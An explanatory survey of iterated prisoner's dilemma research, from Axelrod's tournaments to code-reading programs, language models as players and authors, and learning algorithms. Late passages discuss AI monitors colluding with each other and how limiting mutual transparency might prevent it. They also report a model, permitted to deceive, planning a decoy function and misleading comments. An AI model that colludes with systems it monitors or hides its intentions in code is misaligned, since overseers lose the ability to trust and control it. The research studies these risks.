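Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest program and came first. It averaged 504 points per game, compared with the 600 that each player gets when both always cooperate. The top eight entries were all what Axelrod called nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. Their averages ranged from 472 to 504 points, while the best of the other entries averaged 401.

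The nice entries cooperated with each other almost throughout, so their ranking depended on how they did against the rest. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores, which shows how much a single opponent could matter. Leslie Downing's program estimated how its own moves affected the other player's and chose its moves accordingly. It initially assumed that its moves had no effect, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat punished these defections but cooperated again as soon as Downing's program did, and the program's estimates soon favoured cooperation. Tit for tat scored 597 against it, while grim trigger, which never resumed cooperation, scored 207.

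Another entry, Joss, played tit for tat but defected one time in ten after the opponent had cooperated. In one of its games against tit for tat, Joss's defection in round 6 set off alternating defections, and a second one in round 25 turned these into mutual defection for the rest of the game. Joss won by 241 to 236, but both could have scored 600 by cooperating throughout.

Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats, a more forgiving rule that defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, would have won the tournament. He published his analysis and invited entries for a second tournament. The 62 entries and the random program made a field of 63. This time the entrants didn't know how long the games would last, so they couldn't plan for a final round. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

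Tit for two tats, which the biologist John Maynard Smith entered, came only 24th. Tester was one of the programs that exploited it. Tester defects in the first round to see whether the opponent retaliates. If the opponent does, Tester cooperates once and then plays tit for tat. Otherwise it soon starts defecting every other round. Tit for two tats never retaliates against this pattern, so it averages 1.5 points per round while Tester averages 4.

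Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties: it was nice, it retaliated at once, it forgave after one punishment, and its behaviour was easy for opponents to recognise. He also advised players not to envy an opponent's score. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a game, because it never defects more often than the opponent. It won both tournaments because it scored fairly well with almost everyone.

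### Running the second tournament again

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran programs submitted to the second survive. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues adapted these programs to modern compilers and ran the tournament 25,000 times. The results vary between runs because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the runs, with an average score of 2.878 per round, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31 percent, with an average of 2.861, so Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner with different random numbers.

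Most other entries finished within a few places of their original rank. Among the top entries, Danny Champion's moved the most, falling from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found and corrected an error in its code that let a count from one match carry over into the next, but they don't know whether the error affected Axelrod's results.

Borufsen's program usually plays like tit for tat, but it can break out of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems random or very uncooperative, and if so it switches to defecting. These precautions brought little benefit in the original field, where the average entry cooperated 75 percent of the time. Many entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and had designed their programs to cooperate with it.

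Knight and colleagues tested how much the result depended on which rules had entered by adding newer rules from a library of 209. They ran a tournament with every possible group of one to four added rules, almost 79 million tournaments in all.

| Field | Won by tit for tat | Won by Borufsen's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original 63 | 63% | 31% |
| One rule added | 85% | 15% |
| Two rules added | 72% | 27% |
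| Three rules added | 61% | 37% |
| Four rules added | 75% | 22% |

Tit for tat is therefore hard to displace as long as the original entries make up most of the field. But with all 209 newer rules included, the best original entry was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had described eleven of the top sixteen rules in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. An automated search had tuned those eleven to score highly against more than 170 opponents. The leading rules cooperated with each other but exploited weaker ones, contrary to Axelrod's advice.

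Noise also hurt tit for tat. When each move in the original field had a 1 percent chance of being reversed, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit for tat finished behind Borufsen's entry, which came tenth. In the larger field, the best original entry came fifth with 1 percent noise and third with 5 percent. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have prepared for errors if Axelrod had announced them.

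### What winning a tournament means

A rule's score depends on its opponents, and no rule is best against all of them. In a field made up mostly of programs that choose each move by coin toss, "always defect" would average close to 3 per round and tit for tat only about 2.25. A tournament therefore can't prove that a rule is best in general, but it can show that the rule does well against a varied set of opponents. It can also expose weaknesses that the designers overlooked, as when Tester exploited tit for two tats.

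Rapoport and colleagues argued that the scoring system and the format mattered too. If the winner had been the entry that outscored the most opponents, tit for tat would have come last in the first tournament, with no wins. This is the weaker part of their case, because a player who cares only about outscoring opponents gains nothing from mutual cooperation, and the game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

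Their point about format is stronger. They divided the fifteen programs of the first tournament into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit for tat reached the final most often, 42 percent of the time, but won only 11 percent of the tournaments. The entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 percent.

The finals usually matched nice programs against each other, so a few points at the end of a game could decide the winner. Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry beat tit for tat by 600 to 595. These scores result if both programs cooperate for 198 rounds, only Tideman and Chieruzzi's defects in round 199, and both defect in round 200. Its advantage depended on the game's length being known in advance, which the second tournament's rules prevented.

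### Rules that spread through a population

In a tournament, each rule has one entry no matter how badly it does. Axelrod also simulated a long series of tournaments in which a rule's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. Paul Harrington's entry, the only one in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, increased its share for about 200 generations by exploiting weak rules. As those rules disappeared, its score fell, and by generation 1,000 it had died out too. By then, tit for tat was the most common rule and was still growing faster than any other.

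The standard mathematical version of this process is called replicator dynamics. If xᵢ is the share of the population that uses rule i, fᵢ is the rule's average payoff and f̄ is the average for the whole population, then xᵢ changes at the rate

xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Suppose that a population contains only tit for tat and "always defect", and that δ is 0.9. Two tit-for-tat players average 3 and two defectors average 1. When the two rules meet, tit for tat averages 0.9 and the defector 1.4. If x is the share of tit for tat, it spreads when

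3x + 0.9(1 − x) > 1.4x + 1(1 − x), or equivalently x > 1/17.

Tit for tat takes over if it starts with more than about 6 percent of the population, and dies out if it starts with less. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors does worse than they do, but a small group whose members often meet each other can prosper.

### Recovering from errors

Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes fall into long runs of retaliation. Generous tit for tat avoids this by cooperating with some probability g after the other player defects. An opponent who defects once against it gains 2 points and then, with probability 1 − g, loses 3 in the next round. In a long game, defecting brings no expected gain if 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be as high as 1/3. At g = 1/3, two generous players resume cooperation three rounds after an error on average.

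Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated the evolution of such rules in 1992, using a population of players with many different probabilities of cooperating. Generous tit for tat won in the end, but it could not have spread at the start because defectors would have exploited it. Strict tit for tat first had to drive the defectors out, and it then disappeared too.

A year later, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported even better results for another rule in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0. Suppose that two players who use this rule are cooperating when Row defects by accident:

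| Round | Row | Column | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | D, earns 5 | C, earns 0 | Row keeps defecting and Column switches to defection |
| 1 round later | D, earns 1 | D, earns 1 | Both switch to cooperation |
| 2 rounds later | C, earns 3 | C, earns 3 | Both keep cooperating |

The players return to cooperating after two rounds, and this recovery doesn't depend on chance. Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects once by accident against such a player, it earns 5 and so keeps defecting. Nowak and Sigmund considered this an advantage for the population as a whole. Unconditional cooperators can multiply unnoticed among tit-for-tat players, and defectors can then exploit them. Win-stay, lose-shift players prevent this buildup because they exploit unconditional cooperators.

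The rule does poorly against "always defect" because it cooperates every other round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it averages 0.5 per round and the defector averages 3. It also isn't quite in equilibrium with itself at these payoffs, because one round of punishment can't deter a deliberate defection. If T were 4 instead of 5, defecting would gain only 1, and one round of punishment would deter it whenever δ is at least 1/2.

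Error correction also depends on whether players move at the same time. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* studied games in which players take turns, where neither tit for tat nor win-stay, lose-shift recovers from errors. In one set of simulated games, two players using win-stay, lose-shift scored 106.5 each. Two players who punished a defection once and then offered to cooperate again scored 174.8 each, close to the 190 that unconditional cooperators scored.

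### Extortion in a population

Press and Dyson's extortionate rules do well against an opponent who adapts to them, but in a population they also meet each other. A player whose rule secures three times the opponent's gain above 1 averages 3.73 against an unconditional cooperator, who averages 1.91, but two players using this rule both end up with 1. In a population of these two types, extortion therefore spreads only until it reaches a share of 4/9, because beyond that point extortioners meet each other so often that cooperators earn more.

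Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) concluded in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that extortion can help cooperation get started in a reasonably large population but isn't the long-run outcome of evolution. With the payoffs above, an extortioner among defectors averages 1 in the long run, the same as everyone else, so extortioners can become common by chance. Once they make up more than about 52 percent of the population, an unconditional cooperator averages more than 1 and can spread.

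Extortion does better when two populations, such as a host species and the microbes that live inside it, evolve against each other. The faster-evolving population adapts to the extortioners by cooperating, and the slower population benefits. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund call this a Red King effect.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that a different group of Press and Dyson's rules, which they call generous, succeeds within one population. An extortioner takes the larger share of any gain above 1, whereas a generous player accepts the larger share of any shortfall below 3. Two generous players have no shortfall to divide, so they average 3 each. In all but the smallest populations, generous rules resist invasion and can replace any uncooperative rule of the Press and Dyson type. When Knight and colleagues added the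 entries from an earlier Stewart and Plotkin tournament to Axelrod's field, one of these generous rules came first and tit for tat came fourth.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, modelled populations that change in small steps and found that the players' rules moved in cycles, so even generous players may not last. Extortioners helped the population move from selfishness to compliance, in which players never outscore their opponents. Altruists could then undermine the compliant rules, and their spread allowed selfish rules to return.

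### Why no rule is safe from every invasion

Tit for tat is in equilibrium with itself when δ is high enough, but biologists usually require a rule to be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, it outperforms any rare newcomer. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no rule without randomness meets this standard.

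The difficulty comes from newcomers that do equally well. In a population of tit-for-tat players, tit for two tats always cooperates and earns the same as everyone else. Suppose a few players then use suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the opponent. Tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat take turns defecting, and tit for tat averages 2.37 at δ = 0.9. Tit for two tats ignores the first defection and averages 2.7, so it earns slightly more than tit for tat overall and spreads.

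García and van Veelen (2018) describe a more damaging sequence in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Unconditional cooperators can also become common by chance among tit-for-tat players, since both types cooperate and earn 3. At δ = 0.9, once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44 percent of the population, a defector earns more than 3 on average, so defectors can take over.

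Other rules can also invade a population of defectors. Suspicious tit for tat earns the same as the defectors because it defects until its opponent cooperates. Once it makes up more than about 10 percent of the population, a rule that cooperates twice and then plays tit for tat averages more than 1 per round and spreads.

According to the theorem behind these examples, every equilibrium of the repeated game has a path of this kind leading out of it if δ is high enough. García and van Veelen tested this in simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players. Random mutations changed the players' rules, which could grow to any length. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.75, the populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Smarter players would not stop the cycles, because the theorem holds however sophisticated their rules are. The kinds and frequency of mutations affect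 how much of the time a population cooperates.

Mistakes weaken this conclusion. Without them, two rules can earn exactly the same because the situations in which they differ never arise, but when players make mistakes, every situation arises now and then. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a rule can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. "Always defect" and a modified version of tit for tat both meet this condition. The original tit for tat doesn't, because punishing a defection is often not the best reply.

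Predictions also depend on which rules a modeller allows. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Super-additive cooperation* that models of repeated play have generally ignored a class of strategies they call ambiguous reciprocity. Adding these strategies to their own models undermined the cooperation that repetition is supposed to support.

### Entries that recognised each other

For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, organisers held new tournaments in 2004 and 2005. They added noise and let each researcher submit several programs. The 2004 tournament had 223 programs. A team from the University of Southampton won both tournaments with a method that required entering more than one program, which Axelrod's rules had not allowed.

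Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), the members of that team, explain the method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. Each of their programs begins with a fixed series of moves, whatever the opponent does, and compares the opponent's opening with the series that its teammates use. What happens next depends on the result:

- Two ordinary team members cooperate for the rest of the game.
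- If an ordinary member meets the team leader, the member always cooperates and the leader always defects.
- If an ordinary member meets a stranger, it always defects, which keeps the stranger's score down.
- If the leader meets a stranger, it plays an ordinary strong rule, such as tit for tat.

In a 200-round game, the leader can get nearly 1,000 points from a teammate, compared with 600 from steady cooperation. The teammate gets almost nothing. According to *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004), a MetaFilter discussion, Southampton's programs took the top three places in 2004, and many of its others finished at the bottom. Rogers and colleagues found in their own experiments that a team making up less than 15 percent of the field was usually enough.

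A longer opening reduces false matches but uses up more rounds. A program that moves at random matches an eight-move series one time in 256. Noise can also corrupt the series. If one move in ten goes wrong, all eight moves are correct only 43 percent of the time. The team therefore used error-correcting codes from information theory, which make the valid series different enough from each other that a program can still recognise one with a few wrong moves.

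Southampton's programs used their opening moves to identify the opponent's program, much as CliqueBot does by comparing texts. This took several rounds, so the method can't work in a one-shot game. The opening moves are also easier to fake than a matching text, because a rival who learned the leader's opening could play it and then defect against Southampton's ordinary members for the rest of the game.

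The victory is weak evidence about how self-interested players should act. An ordinary member would have scored more by switching to tit for tat, so the team's programs were not in equilibrium with each other. They played this way because one group of people had written them all and cared only about the highest score.

### Language models as players

In recent tournaments, some players have been language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers describe the payoffs and earlier rounds in words, and the model replies with a move. They don't give it a rule to follow, so they have to infer one from how it plays.

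In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a large set of finitely repeated games against each other and against simple strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination. GPT-4 played much like grim trigger, defecting for the rest of the game after its opponent defected once. In a game where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones, GPT-4 failed to alternate between the two options.

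*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played alongside classic rules. More successful players became more common from one phase to the next. The chance that a game would end after any given round was 10 percent (δ = 0.9) in some tournaments, 25 percent (δ = 0.75) in others and 75 percent (δ = 0.25) in one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger and tit for tat can each sustain cooperation when δ is 0.9 or 0.75, but not when it is 0.25.

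The language models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each. They were competitive with the classic rules, but their styles differed. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when games were likely to end immediately, which hurt their results badly. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to return to cooperation after a defection.

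It is unclear how far such results generalise, because small changes to the set-up can alter a model's play. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered models in a tournament with Axelrod's payoffs and found that their lead over the classic strategies grew with the number of rounds. It also warns that the instructions strongly influence the moves, so a prompt praising defection, for example, would bias the results. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as the rounds went on, while GPT-4o in some conditions cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. The payoffs were the same in every language, so a player responding only to payoffs would have behaved the same way in each.

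The models' training data probably also included discussions of tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments, so good play in this game may reflect familiarity with it and may not carry over to a situation that has the same payoffs but looks different. Researchers also cannot assume that a new model will play like an older one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies and generations have become more alike in competitive games but still differ in how much they cooperate.

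## Tournaments and evolutionary models of programs that read code

In 1988 Howard imagined a tournament whose players wear masks but can inspect each other's programs. The forum LessWrong held such a tournament in 2013, and the organiser published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013). Researchers have since studied which code-reading programs spread through a population, and have had language models read and write such programs.

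### The LessWrong tournament

The 21 entries were written in Scheme, a language in which one program can easily run another. Each program played one round against each of the others. It received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to output a move. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. Mennen chose this rule so that neither player would gain from a program's failure to finish.

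The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. Margaret Sy's program, which defected four times in five, won with 39 points. Each pair played only one round, so luck had a large effect. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. A forum user then ran the tournament another hundred times and averaged the scores, which changed the rankings.

| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
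|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with unconditional cooperators, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Copied a simulated move if the opponent passed a further test | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three unconditional cooperators | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

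The two programs with the best averages hardly ever cooperated. In the original run, Quinn's cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators, and selbram's never cooperated, although selbram had expected it to meet many programs that simulate their opponents and to cooperate with them. Defection scored well because several entries would have cooperated even with an unconditional defector. This doesn't contradict the theorems about program equilibrium, because CliqueBot and DupocBot do well when they meet partners that reward cooperation, and this field had few.

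### What went wrong with simulation

Many of the more ambitious entries ran the opponent's code to predict its move. This doesn't work against a program that tosses a coin, because the simulated toss doesn't predict the real one. A program that copied the simulated move cooperated about half the time with an opponent it could safely have defected against. Some entrants wrote afterwards that they would have tested for randomness if they had expected so much randomness in the field.

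Other failures were technical. One program crashed whenever the opponent's code used Scheme's command for running other code, so it failed against opponents that tried to simulate it. A program that simulated Quinn's program twice would use up the ten seconds and get 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. The four longest entries ran code in parallel threads, which let a program stop a simulation that took too long. One entrant submitted a program unchanged after noticing that it cooperated with a defector and defected against its own copy.

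Participants also misjudged what the other entries would be like. Those who worked hardest had prepared for equally elaborate opponents, and some chose not to defect against unconditional cooperators because they expected other programs to test whether they would. One person who submitted an unconditional cooperator had simulated the strategies being discussed on the forum and found that it ranked fairly high against them. Mennen was disappointed with the results and doubted that a second contest would go better unless it was structured better.

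The following year another forum user, tetronian2, tried different rules in *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*. Programs now played repeated games and could run each other but not read the source code. The penalty for running out of time was also smaller. Of the eleven entries, at least one did no simulation and began by playing much like tit for tat. Another had a typo that swapped the two players' moves in its simulations. In 2025 *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* replaced code with a few paragraphs of ordinary language, which all participants could read.

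### Eight programs in one population

Tournament scores reflect programming errors as well as strategy. Duclaux and colleagues avoided such errors by proving how each pair of programs would play instead of running the programs, because the proof searches would have taken far too long to run. Their main library contains eight programs, and their wider collection includes some from Mennen's tournament.

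| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies its move |
| DBot | Runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies it |
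| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates |
| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects |

TitForTatBot checks how the opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator, so despite its name it needs no earlier rounds. The payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and players can choose among the programs at random.

The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, everyone cooperates and gets 2. Both players choose DupocBot at least one time in nine and choose CooperateBot or TitForTatBot the rest of the time. DupocBot is necessary because other programs can exploit those two. If c is the share of CooperateBot and t the share of TitForTatBot, a player who switches to DefectBot earns 3c. A player who switches to OBot earns 2c + 3t, because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot but exploits TitForTatBot. Neither amount may exceed 2, so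 c can be at most 2/3. At that level t can be at most 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for DupocBot.

The second group contains a single equilibrium with partial cooperation. Each player chooses CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third and EBot a sixth. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each earns 1.5 on average. In the third group, everyone defects and gets 0. Players choose either DefectBot alone or a mix of DefectBot and OBot in which OBot's share is at most one third. If OBot's share were larger, a player could profit by switching to CooperateBot, since OBot cooperates with it.

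Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations to find out which group a population would reach. All 1,000 runs ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run and made up at least 15 percent of the final population. It shared the population with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 runs and was the only program left in eight.

A simpler population helps explain this. Suppose it contains only DupocBot and DefectBot, and DupocBot's share is x. DupocBot scores 2 against copies of itself and 0 against DefectBot, so it averages 2x, while DefectBot always scores 0. DupocBot's share therefore grows from any starting level, however small. Tit for tat lacks this advantage in a repeated game because it loses a little to each defector in the first round. But DupocBot's share grows at a rate of 2x²(1 − x), which is very slow while DupocBot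 is rare because its copies seldom meet.

Changing the library affected the result only slightly. The researchers added two programs, one that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot and one that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. DefectBot scores 3 points against the first, while DupocBot scores none. With these additions, 97.5 percent of the populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the 1,000 were still defecting at the end of the longest runs. When the researchers also added CIMCIC and a counterpart that defects if its own defection provably implies the opponent's, all the populations cooperated again.

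In the main library, the outcomes of DupocBot's matches with DBot and EBot depend on how long a proof must be to show that another search fails, which is an unsolved question. The main results assume that DupocBot doesn't find the proof it needs. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 percent of the populations reached full cooperation.

These simulations use replicator dynamics, which leave out random drift and new mutations, so they don't test whether cooperation would last if chance also affected the programs' shares. All the programs in a cooperative population earn the same, so CooperateBot could drift above two thirds of the population and allow DefectBot to invade, much as unconditional cooperators can undermine a population of tit-for-tat players. DupocBot could then spread again if it survived. The eight programs are also a tiny sample of those that someone could write.

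### How much a program must know

In the same paper, Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis under partial transparency, giving each program a list of probabilities for the eight possible opponents instead of its actual opponent's code. All eight programs follow the same kind of rule as the adapted DupocBot. Each cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, which the researchers call the program's caution.

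The probabilities are highest for programs that resemble the real opponent. One version of the experiment measures a program's distance from the real opponent by behaviour, counting how many of the eight programs the two would treat differently. The other measures it by code, counting the edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's and dividing by the size of the larger structure. In both versions, a program at distance d gets a probability proportional to e^(−d/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates the probability on the real opponent.

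To compare the two versions, the researchers define transparency as the average share of the initial uncertainty that a signal removes, where the signal is a program drawn at random according to these probabilities. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. If H bits remain on average, then

t = 1 − H/3.

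A signal that always left two equally likely candidates would leave one bit of uncertainty and have a transparency of 2/3. The signal gives no information about the opponent at t = 0 and identifies the opponent at t = 1.

The researchers varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and found the lowest level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution α | Threshold when resemblance means behaviour | Threshold when it means code |
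|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Outcomes change abruptly at each threshold. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency in the behavioural version, where they cycle among four programs and both players cooperate in about a fifth of encounters.

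Programs that require certainty before cooperating need full transparency. At any lower level, the formula gives every program in the library some probability, including DefectBot, so a program that would defect against DefectBot can never reach the certainty it requires.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems that monitor each other, where cooperation would be collusion. They suggest that designers could discourage collusion by limiting what the systems can learn about each other. The thresholds give little guidance on how strict the limit should be. Whenever transparency is above zero, the real opponent has the highest probability on the list, so a program that responded to the likeliest candidate would always respond to the right one. The programs in the experiment only add up probabilities, so they don't do this. The thresholds also depend on the assumption about failed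 proof searches. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution they also reach it in separate ranges of low transparency.

### Language models as readers of code

A person or a language model can also read a program and estimate what it will do, without simulating it or finding a proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models do this. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public Python library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. They then ran the strategies to find the correct answers.

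The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. It did equally well when the researchers removed the comments and replaced revealing class names, such as the one for tit for tat. When they scrambled almost every name in the code, its accuracy fell only to 84 percent, so it wasn't relying mainly on names. Other models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40 to 80 percent on the original code.

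The models did worse on the 85 strategies that make random choices, which is partly unavoidable. A program that defects 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of cooperating for ten rounds in a row, so even a perfect reader would sometimes give the wrong answer. The test also uses only one very simple opponent. Predicting play is harder when each program's choice depends on the other's, and experts misjudged DupocBot in that setting.

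These models date from 2025 or earlier, and by 2026 newer ones could do much harder work of this kind. Claude models helped Duclaux and colleagues prove how pairs of programs would play each other. But those proofs cover short programs in a specially designed language, whereas the Python strategies average 76 lines and the longest has 278.

### Language models as authors of programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of language models write programs to play against each other. Both players used the model Kimi-K2, and each pair went through ten exchanges. An exchange had four steps:

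1. Each model read the opponent's program from the previous exchange, along with the record of earlier play.
2. It described a strategy in words and then wrote it as a Python program.
3. The two new programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. While running, each could read the other's current code and the moves so far.
4. The models saw the results and began the next exchange.

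In this design, a program can react to its opponent's code before the first move and to the opponent's moves after that, and the model can rewrite the program after seeing how the previous version did. Cooperation in these games therefore can't show that reading code alone would sustain cooperation in a single round.

The researchers traced how much the opponent's code influenced each program's decisions, and found that this influence was highest in the first exchange and then dropped sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma the programs also became simpler, and many turned into versions of tit for tat. These versions weren't quite equilibrium play, because the prompts stated that each match would last ten rounds. A program that defects against plain tit for tat in the last round gains 2 points, and tit for tat can't retaliate within that match.

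The prompts gave each model one of three objectives: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible without deceiving the opponent, or to do so with permission to mislead the opponent whenever it helped. GPT-4o then classified the resulting programs. Cooperative players mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program. Deceptive players tried to exploit the opponent most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Plain score-maximisers mixed defence and exploitation. GPT-4o judged that only about 10 percent of the programs written after the first exchange were unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

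The researchers also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. In one match, a deceptive player planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. Its finished program predicted the move but contained neither the decoy nor the misleading comments.

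All three kinds of player generally scored best against cooperative opponents. The other two kinds exploited cooperative players only moderately, and the deceptive ones didn't score much higher than their opponents. The researchers used the average scores in a model of replicator dynamics. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive players, depending on its initial mix. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximisers always took over. The researchers suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program, while a reciprocal strategy for the Coin Game has to keep track of positions and movements.

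Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the stable populations as approximate program equilibria, but their standard is much weaker than Tennenholtz's, which requires that no player could earn more by switching to any other program. Here the only alternatives were the other two objectives, each represented only by the programs Kimi-K2 wrote for a particular prompt. A different prompt or a better programmer might produce a program that earns more. The researchers also chose the objectives, so the results don't show which one a model would adopt by itself.

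Newer models may also behave differently. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tests four models from 2025 and 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, with a method that had shown a tendency to cooperate in ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the method tests how they respond to past play more than how they read code.

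In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried to overcome CliqueBot's main weakness, which is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that search the opponent's text for signs of similarity or cooperation. Two copies of the model wrote their programs independently, and the programs played 20 rounds against each other. Over ten matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

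Programs with different text can therefore cooperate without agreeing on a text in advance, at least when the same model writes both from the same instructions. Those instructions suggested cooperating at the start and falling back on tit for tat, so it is unclear how much the text comparison contributed to cooperation. They also suggested that a program might cooperate with opponents whose code is very short. A program that did this would be easy to exploit, since a program that always defects needs only one line.

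## Experiments with learning algorithms

A learning algorithm changes its own strategy as it plays, choosing a move more often if that move has scored well. In contrast, people wrote the strategies in Axelrod's tournaments in advance, and replicator dynamics changed only how common each strategy was. The folk theorems show that a repeated game has many equilibria, but they don't show which ones learning algorithms will reach. The simplest algorithms end in mutual defection, even against opponents that would have rewarded cooperation.

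### Why simple learners defect

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret. Regret is what the algorithm would have earned by repeating the best single move in every round, assuming the opponent's moves stayed the same, minus what it actually earned. Several well-known algorithms guarantee that average regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

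In the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee rules out lasting cooperation. Each time the algorithm cooperates, its regret rises by 2 if the opponent also cooperates and by 1 if the opponent defects. An algorithm with an average regret of 0.01 has therefore cooperated in at most one round in a hundred.

Regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves would have stayed the same whatever the algorithm played. Suppose an algorithm cooperates in all 1,000 rounds against tit for tat, earning 3,000 points. The opponent also cooperated 1,000 times, so by this measure constant defection would have earned 5,000. In fact it would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999, or 1,004 in total. An algorithm that minimises regret therefore earns about 1 point per round instead of 3. Another measure, policy regret, accounts for how the opponent would have reacted, but the algorithm can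 learn this only by trying different patterns of play.

### Learning what strategy the opponent uses

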